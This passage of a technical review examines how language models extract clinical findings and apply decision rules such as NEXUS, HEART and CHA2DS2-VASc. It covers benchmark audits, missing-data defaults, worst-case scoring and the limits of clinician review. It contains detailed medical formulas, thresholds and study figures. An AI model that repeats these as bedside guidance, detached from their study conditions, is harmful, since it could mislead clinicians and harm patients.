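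This method of grading can mark an answer correct when the procedure is wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the task is to correct a patient's sodium level for very high blood glucose. The right formula is 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100), which gives 137.2. The LLM calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 and got 135.4. It used the wrong coefficient and left out the subtraction, yet the benchmark accepted the answer.

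Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty records, leaving 940, and graded four steps separately: the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer. A case counted as correct only if all four were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Part of this fall comes from a much narrower tolerance for the final number, so not all 19 points reflect hidden errors of reasoning.

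They used two measures to locate the failures. The conditional correctness of a step is the probability that it is correct given that every earlier step was:

CCᵢ = P(step i correct | steps 1 to i − 1 correct)

The first-error attribution rate is the share of failed cases in which that step was the first to go wrong:

FEᵢ = P(steps 1 to i − 1 correct, step i wrong | case failed)

Suppose a model handles 100 cases. It chooses the wrong formula in 20, extracts a wrong value in 16 of the other 80, and makes an arithmetic mistake in 4 of the remaining 64. Extraction then has a conditional correctness of 64/80, or 80%, and a first-error rate of 16/40, or 40%. If a developer fixes all the formulas and extraction stays at 80%, there will be 20 extraction errors among 100 cases. Extraction's share of the first errors will rise even though the model reads notes as well as before. Conditional correctness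 is therefore the better measure for deciding whether to trust the extraction step.

An LLM from DeepSeek graded the answers. On a sample of 46, its verdicts on extraction matched those of medical experts 78.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the four steps. The experts agreed with each other on extraction only 84.8% of the time.

### Why tools help equations more than scores

Wang and colleagues also built a system, MedRaC, that looks up the formula in a library and has the LLM write a short program to compute the answer. They compared MedRaC with asking the LLM to reason step by step, and with giving the LLM a worked example that used the same calculator. The table shows the percentage of cases in which every step was correct.

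| Model | Type of calculator | Step-by-step reasoning | Worked example | Retrieved formula and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Equation | 43.9 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | Points-based score | 43.1 | 62.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Equation | 43.4 | 67.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Points-based score | 26.6 | 60.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Equation | 8.3 | 21.0 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Points-based score | 6.8 | 25.1 | 31.3 |

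An equation for kidney function needs a few numbers that the note usually states outright. The hard parts for an LLM are remembering the coefficients and multiplying, but the library supplies the coefficients and the code does the multiplication. In a points-based score such as Wells or HEART, the addition is easy, and the hard part is deciding whether a sentence in the note meets a criterion. A retrieved formula lists the criteria without showing how doctors write about them. A worked example does show this, which is probably why GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B scored higher with one than with the tools.

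The error counts for Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation. With the tools, arithmetic errors fell by 83% and formula errors by 78%, but extraction errors fell by only 21% and misreadings of clinical meaning by 27%. Most clinical decision rules are points-based scores or checklists, so an average over all 55 calculators overstates how much the tools help with these rules.

### Errors in the answer key

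The reference answers in MedCalc-Bench came partly from older LLMs. GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the findings, and hand-written Python scripts computed the answers. Two audits have since found serious problems with the results.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five independent runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate every answer in the original test set without seeing the existing one. At least four runs had to agree, allowing for small differences. By this standard, at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently recorded the haemoglobin value as albumin. In another, the question asked for the sodium correction for high glucose in a patient whose glucose was low.

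Physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases. Their answers agreed with the new labels in 37 cases and with the old ones in 10. These figures don't describe the whole data set, because the researchers deliberately chose disputed cases. Only one physician worked on each case. The 27% is mostly one LLM's estimate, and five runs of the same model can make the same mistake.

The other audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, sorted the more than 20 errors it found in the calculator code into four groups:

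- Nine errors of logic or formula. The code for Child-Pugh, a score for liver disease, used a molecular weight for bilirubin of 548.66 instead of 584.66. Another calculator converted fentanyl patches to their morphine equivalent with a factor of 0.13, where current American guidance gives 2.4.
- Five bugs that broke a program or dropped an input. The misspelling "liver_diease" removed the liver points from a widely used index of chronic illness for every patient with liver disease.
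- Three wrong thresholds. CURB-65, a pneumonia score, gave a point for blood urea nitrogen above 19 mg/dL instead of above 20.
- Three errors of rounding or precision.

Wang and colleagues found a similar fault in the code for the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots. The code gave a point to every woman, although the validated rule gives that point only for pregnancy and certain obstetric conditions.

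#### What the audits mean for published figures

An accuracy figure for MedCalc-Bench means little unless the version of the data set is given. Ye and colleagues found that the original labels understated the accuracy of leading models in early 2026 by 16 to 23 percentage points. A difference of a few points between models tested on the original version is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The faulty labels also affect training. In the same study, a small model trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% on the physicians' 50 cases, while a copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%.

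Figures also change meaning as papers cite one another. The March 2026 audit lists MedRaC's accuracy as 53.19%, but Wang and colleagues' own results indicate that 53.19 is how many percentage points one small model, Phi-4-mini, gained, from about 3% to 56%.

#### What the audits mean for people who code rules

The scripts in MedCalc-Bench were short, public and part of a peer-reviewed data set, yet they contained all these errors. Many would be hard to notice in use. A program that leaves out the liver points still returns a plausible number, and a wrong threshold affects only the few patients whose results are close to it.

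A hospital that codes a rule itself should have a second person write the tests from the original publication, and test values just below, at and just above every threshold. For a small rule, it can test every combination. NEXUS has only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of findings, and HEART's five components have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of points, though the thresholds behind those points need their own tests.

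Code written by an LLM needs the same treatment. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write all 55 calculators and check each against eight random examples, with up to four rounds of repair. Given the correct inputs, the finished calculators were right in 94.9% of cases. One calculator searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it matched the shorter word inside the longer one and converted hydrocortisone doses as if they were cortisone. None of the eight examples had exposed this error. The researchers warn that eight random checks may not reach every branch of a program.

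### The newest results

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on a broad set of medical benchmarks. Without a calculator, the models averaged 43.9% on MedCalc-Bench. The other results show that scores change when a model is given the formula.

| System | Data set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V, formula not supplied | MedCalc-Bench Verified, 1,100 cases | 51.9% |
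| GLM-4.6V, formula in the prompt | MedCalc-Bench Verified, 1,100 cases | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7, formula in the prompt | MedCalc-Bench Verified, 275 cases | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing and running code | MedCalc-Bench Verified, latest version at the time | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B for extraction, calculators by GPT-5.5 | MedCalc-Bench Verified v1.0.7, 1,100 cases | 86.7% |

MedCalc-Bench Verified is the corrected version of the original benchmark. The GLM results come from the March 2026 audit. The last row shows the October 2026 system from Zhong and colleagues, who also cite the figure for Claude. Different researchers tested the systems in the bottom two rows under different conditions, so the half-point difference isn't evidence that either is better.

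The audit also estimated how well a stronger model could do. Its author gave GPT-5.2-Thinking the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had got wrong with the formula and some extra guidance, and it solved 140 of them. If it would also have solved all the cases that GLM-4.6V got right, which is plausible but untested, its accuracy would be 94.7%, or 97.4% after allowing for faulty and ambiguous answers.

Zhong and colleagues provide more information about extraction, because they reported how well their system read individual findings. Qwen3-8B, a small model they trained for the task, extracted 97.5% of the required values correctly. The final answer was still wrong in 146 of the 1,100 cases. Extraction errors caused 80 of these, since one misread value can make the final answer wrong, and faulty calculators caused the other 66. The extraction errors were concentrated in calculators that need clinical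 interpretation, including HEART and the Wells score for pulmonary embolism.

The system may have succeeded partly because it learned patterns specific to the benchmark. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples from the same benchmark, and GPT-5.5 repaired the calculators until they matched the benchmark's answers. They tested the system on new patients but not on new calculators. A larger model might extract the findings better, but all these tests use descriptions tidier than most hospital records.

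### Studies on real hospital records

Roeschl and colleagues tested LLMs on routine documents from a German heart centre. They used the discharge letters of 179 patients with atrial fibrillation to calculate CHA₂DS₂-VASc and HAS-BLED. For another 76 patients, who had severe narrowing of the aortic valve, they combined letters and test reports to calculate EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of dying from heart surgery. Two cardiologists independently reviewed each patient's documents without seeing the treating doctors' scores, and a third settled any disagreements.

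The study compared the treating doctors' documented scores with scores obtained by using six LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in three ways. In the first, the LLM read the documents and produced the score itself. In the second, the LLM extracted each finding with the help of passages retrieved from the medical literature, and code calculated the score. The third replaced those passages with the expert-written definitions, and code again calculated the score.

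The researchers measured agreement with the cardiologists on risk categories, such as a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score below 2 versus 2 or above. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as kappa. The average was 0.78 with expert definitions, 0.39 with retrieved literature, 0.32 for the LLMs alone and 0.31 for the treating doctors. The first two methods both used code for the final calculation, so most of the difference between them must come from extraction, which worked much better when the model was given exact definitions of what to look for than when it was given published papers.

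The average accuracy for individual findings was high even for the LLMs alone:

| Score | LLM alone | Expert definitions and code |
|---|---|---|
| HAS-BLED | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 91.7% | 97.4% |
| EuroSCORE II | 91.9% | 95.0% |

Small differences in accuracy per finding add up over a whole score. CHA₂DS₂-VASc has seven findings. If errors were independent, 91.7% accuracy per finding would mean that all seven were correct in about 55% of patients, while 97.4% accuracy would mean about 83%.

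Accuracy was lower for findings that need interpretation, such as the NYHA class, which grades how much heart failure limits a patient's activity. The two cardiologists also agreed least on these findings.

The comparison with the treating doctors shows little about how well a doctor would calculate the score if asked to do it carefully. It used whatever score they had written down during a busy day, possibly copied from an earlier visit, and they had recorded HAS-BLED for only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation. The reference answers also came from the documents alone and assumed that missing laboratory values were normal, so the study measured how well the systems read the record, which may itself have been wrong about the patient. The researchers had also checked the scanned text by hand and corrected errors that affected the findings, which nobody would do for an unattended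 system.

An earlier paper, *Quality Improvement in the Preoperative Evaluation*, compared CHA₂DS₂-VASc scores from an automated system with physicians' manual calculations for 224 patients awaiting surgery. The total scores had a kappa of 0.42, and the two methods agreed completely in only 28% of patients. They agreed well on past blood clots, coronary disease and diseased leg arteries, but poorly on hypertension, diabetes and heart failure, many cases of which the manual calculations had missed. This pattern isn't surprising, because a clot is an event that somebody records, whereas hypertension may appear in a note only as a drug or a series of readings.

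The wording of a question can also change what a model extracts. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B answered 1,664 questions about real patients with 95.3% accuracy. When the researchers reworded the questions, the model got one version right and the other wrong in 38 cases (2.3%). The hospital therefore has to test the system again after any change to a prompt.

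None of these studies covers HEART or Wells. Both rules depend more on symptoms and clinical opinion than CHA₂DS₂-VASc does, so extraction is likely to be less accurate for them.

### Structured fields and free text

A system should take a finding from a structured field whenever a reliable one exists. Age can be calculated from the date of birth, and a laboratory result comes with its unit and the time of the sample, which removes several of the errors in the table above. MIMIC-Note-Extract used an LLM only where simple rules were not enough, partly to save money. Designers still have to specify which value the system uses when there are several. If a patient's heart rate was 112 on arrival and 94 an hour later, the PERC result can depend on that choice.

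Structured fields rarely contain every finding a decision rule needs. For the HEART score, they can supply the patient's age and troponin, but the patient's history is in free text. All five NEXUS criteria depend on a clinician's examination or judgement, and many hospitals record the results only in the clinical note.

Sometimes the text also lacks facts that the rule needs, and a better model can't extract them. Vera Zúñiga examined 584 published case reports and found that the documented facts were enough to determine the risk category in 52% of them. The figure was 90% for PERC but only 13% for HEART.

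The same problem affects how researchers measure extraction. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), a study of stroke records, compared entries by LLMs with entries by hospital staff, who had used both written reports and structured tables. Some of the staff's entries had no support in the reports given to the models, and some reports contained findings that the staff had never entered. A hospital that tests extraction against an existing registry would count both kinds of mismatch as errors by the model.

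### When an AI system drafted the note

Extraction treats the note as a record of what a clinician saw and heard. If an AI system drafted the note from a recorded conversation, the sentence "no midline tenderness" might come from an examination, from a remark by the patient, or from the drafting system adding text that normal notes usually contain. An extraction model would copy the sentence correctly in all three cases, and the quotation check would succeed because the words are in the note. In the last two cases, unless the signing clinician notices the problem, the rule receives a finding that nobody observed.

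High extraction accuracy is less reassuring for AI-drafted notes. In Vera Zúñiga's main test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes and another Claude model read them. A small comparison with notes written by Qwen suggested that using the same model family for both tasks raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4). A hospital that uses related models to write and read its notes could see a similar gain even if the notes describe patients no better. Roeschl and colleagues' results may not apply to AI-drafted notes either, since their patients were treated between 2020 and July 2023, mostly before AI drafting became common.

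An AI system can also copy a risk score that is already in the record, even one that another AI system wrote. Roeschl and colleagues deleted the doctors' own risk scores from the letters before testing so that the LLMs couldn't repeat them. In ordinary use, a drafting system might write "low risk, HEART score 3" into a note, and a second system might treat it as the clinician's assessment. Hospitals can reduce this danger by marking which sentences an AI system drafted and by excluding earlier scores from extraction.

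To test extraction on AI-drafted notes, a hospital needs evidence that doesn't come from the note, such as the recording or a second examination of the patient. For a short rule, avoiding extraction may be simpler. An examiner can enter the five NEXUS findings in five boxes in a few seconds, and software can then apply the rule without anyone approving the result.

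## How errors and missing findings change the decision

A hospital that wants a rule to run unattended needs to know how often the system would make a wrong decision, such as withholding an X-ray from a patient with a neck injury. Extraction studies mostly report how often systems get individual findings right. The two figures can differ widely, depending on the rule's logic and on how the system treats findings that the record doesn't mention.

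### A worked example with NEXUS

Suppose an LLM extracts the five NEXUS findings from clinical notes. For illustration, assume that it detects 95% of the findings that are present and correctly reports 98% of those that are absent, and that its errors are independent.

NEXUS clears a patient only if all five findings are absent. The system will therefore wrongly clear a patient with k true findings if it misses all k and makes no false entry among the other 5 − k:

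P(wrongly cleared) = 0.05ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁻ᵏ

The chance that the system fails to order imaging for a patient with one true finding is 0.05 × 0.98⁴, or 4.6%. For a patient with two, the chance falls to 0.2%, because the system orders imaging if it reads either finding correctly. A patient with no findings avoids imaging only if the system gets all five right, so it sends 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of these patients for an X-ray they don't need.

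Now suppose that doctors leave 10% of true findings out of the note, and that the system treats an unstated finding as absent. It detects 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of true findings and wrongly clears 13.4% of patients who have one. That is almost three times the previous error rate, although the LLM reads the notes as well as before.

If every injured patient with a finding in the original NEXUS study had only that one finding, sensitivity would fall from 99% to about 95%. With the gaps in documentation, it would fall to about 86%. These are worst cases in this example, because many patients have several findings.

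Specificity could rise from 12.9% to as much as 15.7%, or 23.3% with the gaps, because the system would also overlook findings in uninjured patients and spare them an X-ray. A hospital that judged the system by the number of X-rays avoided would mistake these errors for an improvement.

Errors in real notes are unlikely to be independent. A hurried doctor may leave out the whole neck examination, which removes several findings at once. If doctors omit each finding independently 10% of the time, the system wrongly clears 2% of patients with two true findings. If instead one note in ten omits all five findings, it wrongly clears about 10% of them. Assuming independence makes the system look safer than it is for patients with several findings.

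### The same error in a points-based score

CHA₂DS₂-VA is the CHA₂DS₂-VASc stroke risk score without the patient's sex. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and vascular disease, two for a past stroke, one for age 65 to 74, and two for age 75 or over. Suppose a hospital recommends a blood thinner at a score of 2 or more, and the system fails to extract high blood pressure for two patients who have it.

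| Patient | Correct score | Score without high blood pressure | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 68, no other risk factor | 2 | 1 | Changes from treatment to no treatment |
| Man aged 78 with a past stroke | 5 | 4 | None |

In general, losing or adding a finding worth w points can change the decision only if the score from all the other findings, S, is just below the threshold T:

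T − w ≤ S < T

NEXUS fits the same formula with T = 1 and w = 1, so one finding determines the decision only if the other four are absent. The rate of wrong decisions therefore depends on how many patients are close to the threshold. A clinic with many patients in their late sixties could have far more wrong decisions than a stroke ward using the same software.

Accuracy per finding therefore doesn't give the rate of wrong decisions. If a patient has one of the five NEXUS findings, a program that records all five as absent is 80% accurate but wrongly clears the patient. Strict grading can instead overstate the rate of wrong decisions. Wang and colleagues count a calculation as correct only if every extracted value is right, so they would fail the 78-year-old's case even though the advice is correct. Evaluators can measure the rate directly by running the rule on the extracted findings and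 again on verified ones, then counting the decisions that differ, with separate counts for missed injuries and needless scans.

### CDR-Agent's default values

The LLM in CDR-Agent is instructed to list a finding only if the note makes clear whether it is present. The published NEXUS program then looks up each of its five findings in that list and defaults to "False" for any that are missing. An empty list therefore produces "Imaging not necessary", so a note with no information about the patient's neck leads to the same decision as a complete examination with normal results.

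Xiang and colleagues chose this approach, which they call "negative" imputation, to stop the LLM from inventing values that would lead to needless scans. They write that clinicians could supply the missing findings in practice, but the tests ran without a clinician. They also plan to explore other ways to fill the gaps. CDR-Agent has an error message that prompts a person to step in if a program fails to run, but a missing finding doesn't make the NEXUS program fail, because the program uses the default instead.

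NEXUS clears a patient only after a clinician has established that all five findings are absent. With these defaults, the system instead clears a patient unless the note contains evidence of at least one of them.

### Testing the claim of caution

Xiang and colleagues measured the sensitivity and specificity of CDR-Agent's recommendations on the same synthetic and public notes they had used to test how well it selected rules.

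| System | Synthetic notes: sensitivity | Synthetic notes: specificity | Public notes: sensitivity | Public notes: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.818 | 0.708 | 0.936 | 0.652 |
| CDR-Agent with GPT-4o | 0.983 | 0.687 | 0.683 | 0.983 |
| CDR-Agent with GPT-4o-mini | 0.987 | 0.583 | 0.717 | 0.967 |
| CDR-Agent with GPT-4 | 0.966 | 0.711 | 0.786 | 1.000 |

The CDR-Agent paper describes the system as conservative on the public notes, often because the notes contain too little information to recommend imaging with confidence. It also claims that CDR-Agent outperforms GPT-4o alone at both avoiding unnecessary imaging and finding most of the patients with a positive diagnosis, but the table doesn't support this. When CDR-Agent used GPT-4o, its sensitivity on the public notes was 25 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's alone, and its specificity on the synthetic notes was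 two points lower.

"Conservative" is also a misleading description for a rule like NEXUS, because withholding a scan when information is missing limits scanner use but puts injured patients at risk. If a clinician can't tell whether a patient has midline tenderness, NEXUS doesn't clear the patient.

CDR-Agent's sensitivity of 0.683 is the share of patients apparently scanned by doctors for whom it also recommended a scan. It doesn't mean that CDR-Agent missed about a third of injuries. The public notes had no diagnosis labels, so GPT-4o inferred from each note whether the patient had received the imaging in question. These rules exist because doctors scan many patients who don't need it, so CDR-Agent may have been right not to recommend some of those scans. GPT-4o could also have inferred some labels wrongly, and using it to create the labels may have favoured the system that consisted of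 GPT-4o alone.

Xiang and colleagues scored only the rules that a system had selected correctly, so the sensitivity figure excludes any rule the system failed to select. CDR-Agent selected exactly the labelled rules in only about half of the public notes. The two systems also made different selection errors, so their scores probably cover different sets of cases.

The synthetic notes provide better labels, because they record whether each child had a brain or abdominal injury. But these notes stated every finding, so CDR-Agent never had to use its defaults, and its sensitivity of 0.983 is no evidence that the defaults are safe. On the public notes, sensitivity dropped to 0.683. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the change of labels caused the drop, but the defaults could also explain it.

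One comparison suggests that extraction errors also contributed to the shortfall. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-4o, sensitivity on the public notes rose from 0.683 to 0.786, and specificity rose as well. The notes were the same, so missing information can't explain the whole shortfall. Repeating the test with every default set to "present" would show how many decisions depended on unstated findings, but Xiang and colleagues don't report doing this.

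### Computing the best and worst cases

A system can often make a safe decision even if some findings are missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test. Let S_min be the patient's score if every missing finding adds as little as possible, S_max the score if every missing finding adds as much as possible, and T the threshold for action.

- If S_min ≥ T, the patient reaches the threshold whatever the missing findings are.
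- If S_max < T, the patient can't reach it.
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the known findings don't settle the decision.

If nobody recorded whether the 78-year-old with a past stroke has high blood pressure, his CHA₂DS₂-VA score is either 4 or 5, and the system can recommend treatment in both cases. If the same information is missing for the 68-year-old, the score is either 1 or 2, so the system has to find out whether the patient has high blood pressure before making a recommendation.

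For NEXUS, the method helps mainly with patients who need imaging. One documented finding is enough to order the X-ray, even if the other four are unknown. To clear a patient, the system needs all five findings documented as absent. PERC works the same way, which probably explains why Vera Zúñiga found that published case reports settled the PERC result in 90% of cases. Many patients in such reports are seriously ill, and failing a single criterion settles the result. The record is more likely to lack the necessary findings for healthier patients, whom PERC and NEXUS could spare a test.

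#### How the methods compare

Vera Zúñiga tested several ways of handling missing findings on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, using six calculators that included HEART, PERC and the Wells score. Each finding had a 30% chance of being left out of the note, and half of the cases were chosen so that the note didn't determine the risk category. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the findings, and a simulated clinician answered questions. In the best-and-worst-case method, code asked only about findings that could change the category, one at a time. A separate LLM agent, Claude Opus 5.5, read the note itself and decided what to ask. When the simulated clinician was set to be "unreliable", it couldn't answer 10% of the questions and answered another 5% wrongly.

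| Method | Questions per case | Correct category, reliable clinician | Risk set too low, reliable clinician | Correct category, unreliable clinician | Risk set too low, unreliable clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing finding | 1.78 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Compute best and worst cases, then ask | 0.92 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| LLM agent | 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 0.5% |
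| Treat missing findings as normal | 0.21 | 91.2% | 8.5% | 88.0% | 8.4% |

(The question counts are for the reliable clinician.)

Computing the best and worst cases halved the number of questions with no loss of accuracy. Treating missing findings as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a risk category. Yet this method had the highest overall accuracy with the unreliable clinician, because the other methods asked more questions and so more often got no answer. They then left the case undecided, which counted as an error. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy could therefore choose to treat missing findings as normal, which is the most dangerous method.

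The amount of missing information also matters. In a further test, Vera Zúñiga assumed perfect extraction and adjusted the results to the natural share of unsettled cases.

| Findings missing | Cases the note doesn't settle | Accuracy if missing means normal | Accuracy with best and worst cases | Questions per case with best and worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 0.33 |
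| 30% | 61% | 89.9% | 99.7% | 1.14 |
| 50% | 82% | 82.4% | 99.4% | 2.16 |

The absolute figures are probably optimistic because one physician designed the study, the notes were synthetic, and a real clinician would make less predictable mistakes. On the published case reports, where the system couldn't ask questions, treating missing findings as normal gave the right category in only 69% of cases, and in 22% of cases for the HEART score.

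Computing the best and worst cases protects against unknown findings, but not against wrong ones. If the LLM reports a present finding as absent, the code computes the wrong range. One remedy is to ask the clinician to confirm uncertain values that could change the decision. In the synthetic cases, 18 such confirmations caught 9 errors. A much stricter confidence threshold led to about 990 confirmations, which caught 19 errors.

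#### Letting the LLM decide whether it knows enough

Watanabe and colleagues tested whether LLMs could recognise by themselves when missing information matters. They wrote 94 cases for 16 scoring systems and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model only on the scores it could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were almost always right. When the known findings didn't settle the answer, GPT-5.2 reported this in only 11% of cases with a plain prompt, and the best model, Llama 4 Maverick, did so in 64%. Most of the other responses were premature decisions.

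A prompt that urged extreme caution raised these figures to between 43% and 86%. But it also made some models refuse to answer when they had enough information. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on answerable cases fell from 81% to 62%. Asking the models to review their own answers didn't help.

When the models reasoned step by step, they made 125 errors. In 102 of them, the model assumed a plausible value for a finding the case didn't mention, usually that it was absent. Removing a program's defaults is therefore not enough if the LLM makes the same assumption before the program runs.

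Newer models may be much better at this. In Vera Zúñiga's test, Claude Opus 5.5 decided too early in 0.2% of cases with the reliable clinician and 2.7% with the unreliable one. It had a calculator and could ask questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. Asking about every missing finding, or asking until the best and worst cases led to the same decision, never resulted in an early decision in either condition.

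### The cost of each alternative

*Asking* takes clinicians' time and only helps if someone can answer. It is compatible with full automation, because a clinician can answer a question without approving the decision, but it rules out running the rule when nobody is available. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a system that calculated, during anaesthesia, a patient's risk of nausea and vomiting. When a finding was missing, the physician couldn't get it from the patient, who was already unconscious.

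Escalating the whole case to a clinician is safer than guessing, but it can remove most of the benefit of automation. A system that escalated every case whose HEART category couldn't be determined from the report would have escalated 87% of the published case reports. Ordinary notes may be more or less complete than published reports, so a hospital has to measure the escalation rate on its own records.

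*Assuming the dangerous value* is easy to program and needs no clinician. For NEXUS, it means treating every unstated finding as present. In the illustration above, if doctors leave out 10% of all findings, whether present or absent, the system wrongly clears only 2.7% of patients who have one true finding, but it sends about 47% of patients with no findings for an X-ray they don't need. If doctors leave out 30%, it sends about 85% of patients with no findings for an unnecessary X-ray.

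For some decisions, neither value of a missing finding is safe to assume. If a system assumes the 68-year-old has high blood pressure, it may recommend a blood thinner he doesn't need, which can cause serious bleeding. If it assumes he doesn't, he may have a preventable stroke. Comparing the best and worst cases doesn't settle which harm to risk, so a clinician has to find out whether he has high blood pressure or decide which risk to take.

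Statisticians often estimate a missing value from the patient's other data. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* prefers this method to leaving the finding out or using the average for all patients, but notes that it requires a suitable data set. *Real-time handling of Missing Predictor Values* (Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues, 2020) adds that many of these methods need immediate access to other patients' data, which makes them hard to use in routine care. *Missing data and prediction* warns that filling gaps with zero often gives poor predictions if the missing finding is influential. Estimation works better for models that predict a probability than for rules like NEXUS. If a finding is uncommon, its most likely value is "absent", so the estimate gives the same answer as CDR-Agent's default.

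Treating a missing finding as absent is reasonable only when researchers developed and validated the rule that way. *Development of risk prediction models to predict urine culture growth for adults*, a protocol for a study of hospital records, assumes that past diagnoses and procedures did not occur if they aren't in the record, because the researchers can't distinguish events that didn't happen from events that weren't recorded. The model's accuracy then reflects that assumption, at least in hospitals with similar records. The published accuracy of NEXUS, by contrast, comes from clinicians who assessed all five findings.

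### Errors that repeat across patients

A fault in a program or an LLM affects every patient in the same situation, whereas a doctor who forgets to ask about alcohol makes that mistake with one patient, and the next doctor may remember. If a hospital changes its note template so that intoxication no longer has its own line, a system with CDR-Agent's defaults could treat every undocumented case as sober from then on.

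A fault of this kind affected British general practices for years. QRISK2 estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, which doctors use to decide whether to offer statins. In April 2016, TPP found that the version of QRISK2 built into its records system, SystmOne, could give wrong scores. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), this version left out some clinical codes and wrongly matched others between two coding systems. The errors affected about 100 patients in each of 2,600 practices.

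The fault was in how the software obtained the findings. According to NHS England's letter to doctors, reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, scores may have been wrong since 2009 if SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record. The fault didn't affect scores when a doctor cleared the calculator and entered the findings by hand. The average error was fairly small, and the main danger was to patients whose score moved across the threshold for treatment. The British regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk low. The case shows that such a fault can spread across thousands of practices and last for seven years, though it doesn't show that such faults usually cause serious harm.

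Other hospital software has similar problems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in how alert systems handled the route by which a drug enters the body. Some caused false alerts and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes an earlier analysis in which Wright and others concluded that such malfunctions are widespread and that hospitals' checks often miss them before they reach users.

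Shared errors also make a second check less useful. If two readers each miss a finding with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both miss it is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reader misses a finding in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.25% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, as might happen when the same LLM reads the same note twice, both miss it in about 4%, so the second reading catches only about a fifth of the first reading's errors. Two clinicians' errors aren't fully independent either, because they may have had the same training or rely on the same incomplete note, but they have more ways to differ than two copies of one model.

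An LLM can have high average sensitivity and still make the same error repeatedly at one hospital. Suppose it misreads an abbreviation for neck tenderness that only one hospital in twenty uses. It might miss every case of tenderness at that hospital, yet its average sensitivity across all twenty could still be 95%. A large test at other hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem.

A software fault that affects many patients is easier to trace than scattered human errors, if the hospital keeps the extracted findings and records the software version. The hospital can then correct the program, rerun it on old cases and contact the patients whose result changes. TPP did something similar by recalculating scores and listing four groups of patients for doctors to review first. But the new scores used current data, so they also reflected later changes in age, health and treatment. Some patients already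 taking statins now had a score below the treatment threshold, and doctors couldn't tell what the score would have been without the drug.

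## What human verification catches and misses

Hospitals usually guard against errors like these by having a clinician check the system's work. How effective this is depends on what the clinician compares the work with and how often people notice mistakes in output that looks reasonable.

### Five forms of review

A policy that "a clinician reviews the output" could mean any of these:

| Form of review | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
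|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Results that look wrong for this patient | Plausible results that rest on a wrong finding |
| Checking each finding against its source | Misread values, missed negations, invented evidence | A badly chosen rule, faulty code, and whatever the note omits or gets wrong |
| Working out the result independently | Most errors of selection, extraction and computation | Errors the clinician makes too, for instance by trusting the same faulty note |
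| Reviewing a sample | Faults that recur across many patients | Most individual errors, and rare faults |
| Seeing only escalated cases | Errors in cases the system marks as uncertain | Errors the system makes with confidence |

Suppose a note describes tenderness along the midline of the neck, but the LLM records no tenderness. A doctor who compares the LLM's five findings with the note will probably spot the mistake, but one who sees only "NEXUS negative, no imaging" has no reason to object. Neither doctor would notice a normal finding that an AI drafting tool had added to the note.

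The top three forms put a clinician in every case, so they keep the system below the delegation boundary. Sampling and escalation are compatible with full automation, but they protect fewer patients. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a hospital reviews 50 out of 1,000, there is about a 36% chance that the sample contains no errors. Sampling also usually happens after the system has acted. If the hospital samples only from the system's outputs, it will miss patients for whom the system should have run a rule but didn't. To find them, it has to sample from everyone who came in with the relevant complaint.

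Escalation can catch only the errors that the system flags. If the system assigns high confidence to 12 of its 20 wrong outputs and doesn't flag them, all 12 take effect, however carefully clinicians review the other eight. Escalating more outputs may help little. Vera Zúñiga found that a much stricter threshold led to far more confirmations but caught few extra errors.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

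Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without noticing that it is wrong or incomplete. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

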